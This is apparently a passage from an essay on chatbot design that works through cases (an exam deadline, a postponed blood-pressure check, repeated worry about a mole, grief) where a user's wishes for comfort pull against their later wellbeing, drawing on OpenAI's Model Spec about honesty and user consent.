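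A deadline would change the answer. Suppose he mentions that he was ill for two weeks and that the form to request a later exam closes at midnight. He may be too upset to realise that the form could help him, so the chatbot should break its promise openly: "I'll go back to listening after this, but do you want to send that form before it closes at midnight?" OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduces extra principles for users aged 13 to 17, but a 15-year-old who is cross about chemistry can still vent like anyone else. If he writes that he can't see the point of being alive if he fails, the chatbot should ask directly whether he is thinking of suicide, and help him reach a crisis line and an adult he trusts.

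### The postponed blood-pressure check

The woman wants to hear that she'll be fine and wants no more talk of the nurse. The chatbot can drop the subject of the nurse after one last mention, but it can't tell her she'll be fine. It should give up a little of her immediate calm for her later wellbeing because of the reading, her father's stroke and the three weeks she has already waited. One more sentence about the check will irritate her briefly, but going another month without it could do her much more harm.

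"I can't promise that, because I don't know what your blood pressure usually is. But since you feel well, a reading like yours calls for a check this week, not an ambulance tonight. The nurse is free on Thursday at 8:40, and I'll book it if you say yes. If not, I'll leave it alone tonight, and we can talk about whatever you like."

If she says no, the chatbot doesn't book the check. The Model Spec forbids a model to go beyond what the user has agreed to, even when that seems to be in the user's best interest. The chatbot also has to keep its promise to talk about something else. Before she goes, it could ask whether it may mention the check once tomorrow, so she can reconsider after some sleep.

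If she already has a check booked for Friday, the chatbot no longer has a reason to press her and should focus on comforting her. If she says during the day that she understands the risk and has decided against a check, the chatbot can tell her plainly that it disagrees and then stop raising it. If there are signs of an emergency, the chatbot should bring them up even if she wants to talk about something else.

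### A mole, for the fifth time today

A man found a mole on his shoulder last week. The chatbot has told him that a doctor should look at it, and he has an appointment on Tuesday. Since breakfast he has asked five times whether the mole is harmless. The chatbot should put his later wellbeing ahead of his request and his immediate calm, because another soothing answer would probably lead him to keep seeking reassurance. It also can't judge the mole, and it has no more practical help to offer because he already has an appointment.

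"I still can't tell you whether the mole is harmless, and I don't think a fifth answer from me would settle it. The doctor will look at it on Tuesday. Four days is a long time to wonder, and I'm sorry. Has it changed since this morning, or is it the same worry coming back?"

This man opens the app every couple of hours, which makes him an excellent customer by the usual commercial measures. A chatbot that gave him a fresh, friendly verdict each time would score very well on daily use.

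If he answers that the mole has started to bleed, that is new information, and the chatbot should suggest ringing the practice today instead of waiting. If a dermatologist had examined the mole last month and found it harmless, and it looked the same now, even the Tuesday appointment might be a mistake. The chatbot should also reread its earlier answers, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. If it called the mole "almost certainly nothing" at nine and "possibly serious" at noon, he has a good reason to keep asking, and it should correct itself by saying, "I've given you two different answers today, but I can't tell whether the mole is serious."

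### Grief, where nothing can be fixed

A man's mother died nine days ago. He writes, "I keep picking up the phone to ring her." Practical help yields completely, and the chatbot shouldn't invent a task so as to have something to offer. A playlist or a list of bereavement groups would suggest that he has a problem to work on. An automatic line about grief counselling would be the kind of referral Askell and colleagues warn about. A better reply is short:

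"Of course you do. She was the person you rang. What would you have told her today?"

Comfort and honesty can still conflict. Suppose he tells the chatbot about his Sunday calls with his mother and then asks, "She knew I loved her, didn't she?" A plain yes would soothe him, and most friends would say it. The Model Spec doesn't allow even white lies of this kind. In its example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the model mustn't say it is sure she will. The chatbot can instead use what the man has told it: "I didn't know her, so I can't speak for her. But you rang her every Sunday for twenty years, and that gave her a lot of chances to hear it."

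Practical help becomes welcome as soon as he mentions something that can be done. If he writes that he has to cancel his mother's phone contract and can't face explaining why, the chatbot could draft the letter straight away, and that may comfort him more than another question about her. The right response could also change over time. If he is still writing every night six months later and mentions that he no longer returns his sister's calls, the chatbot should keep listening but also ask about his sister.
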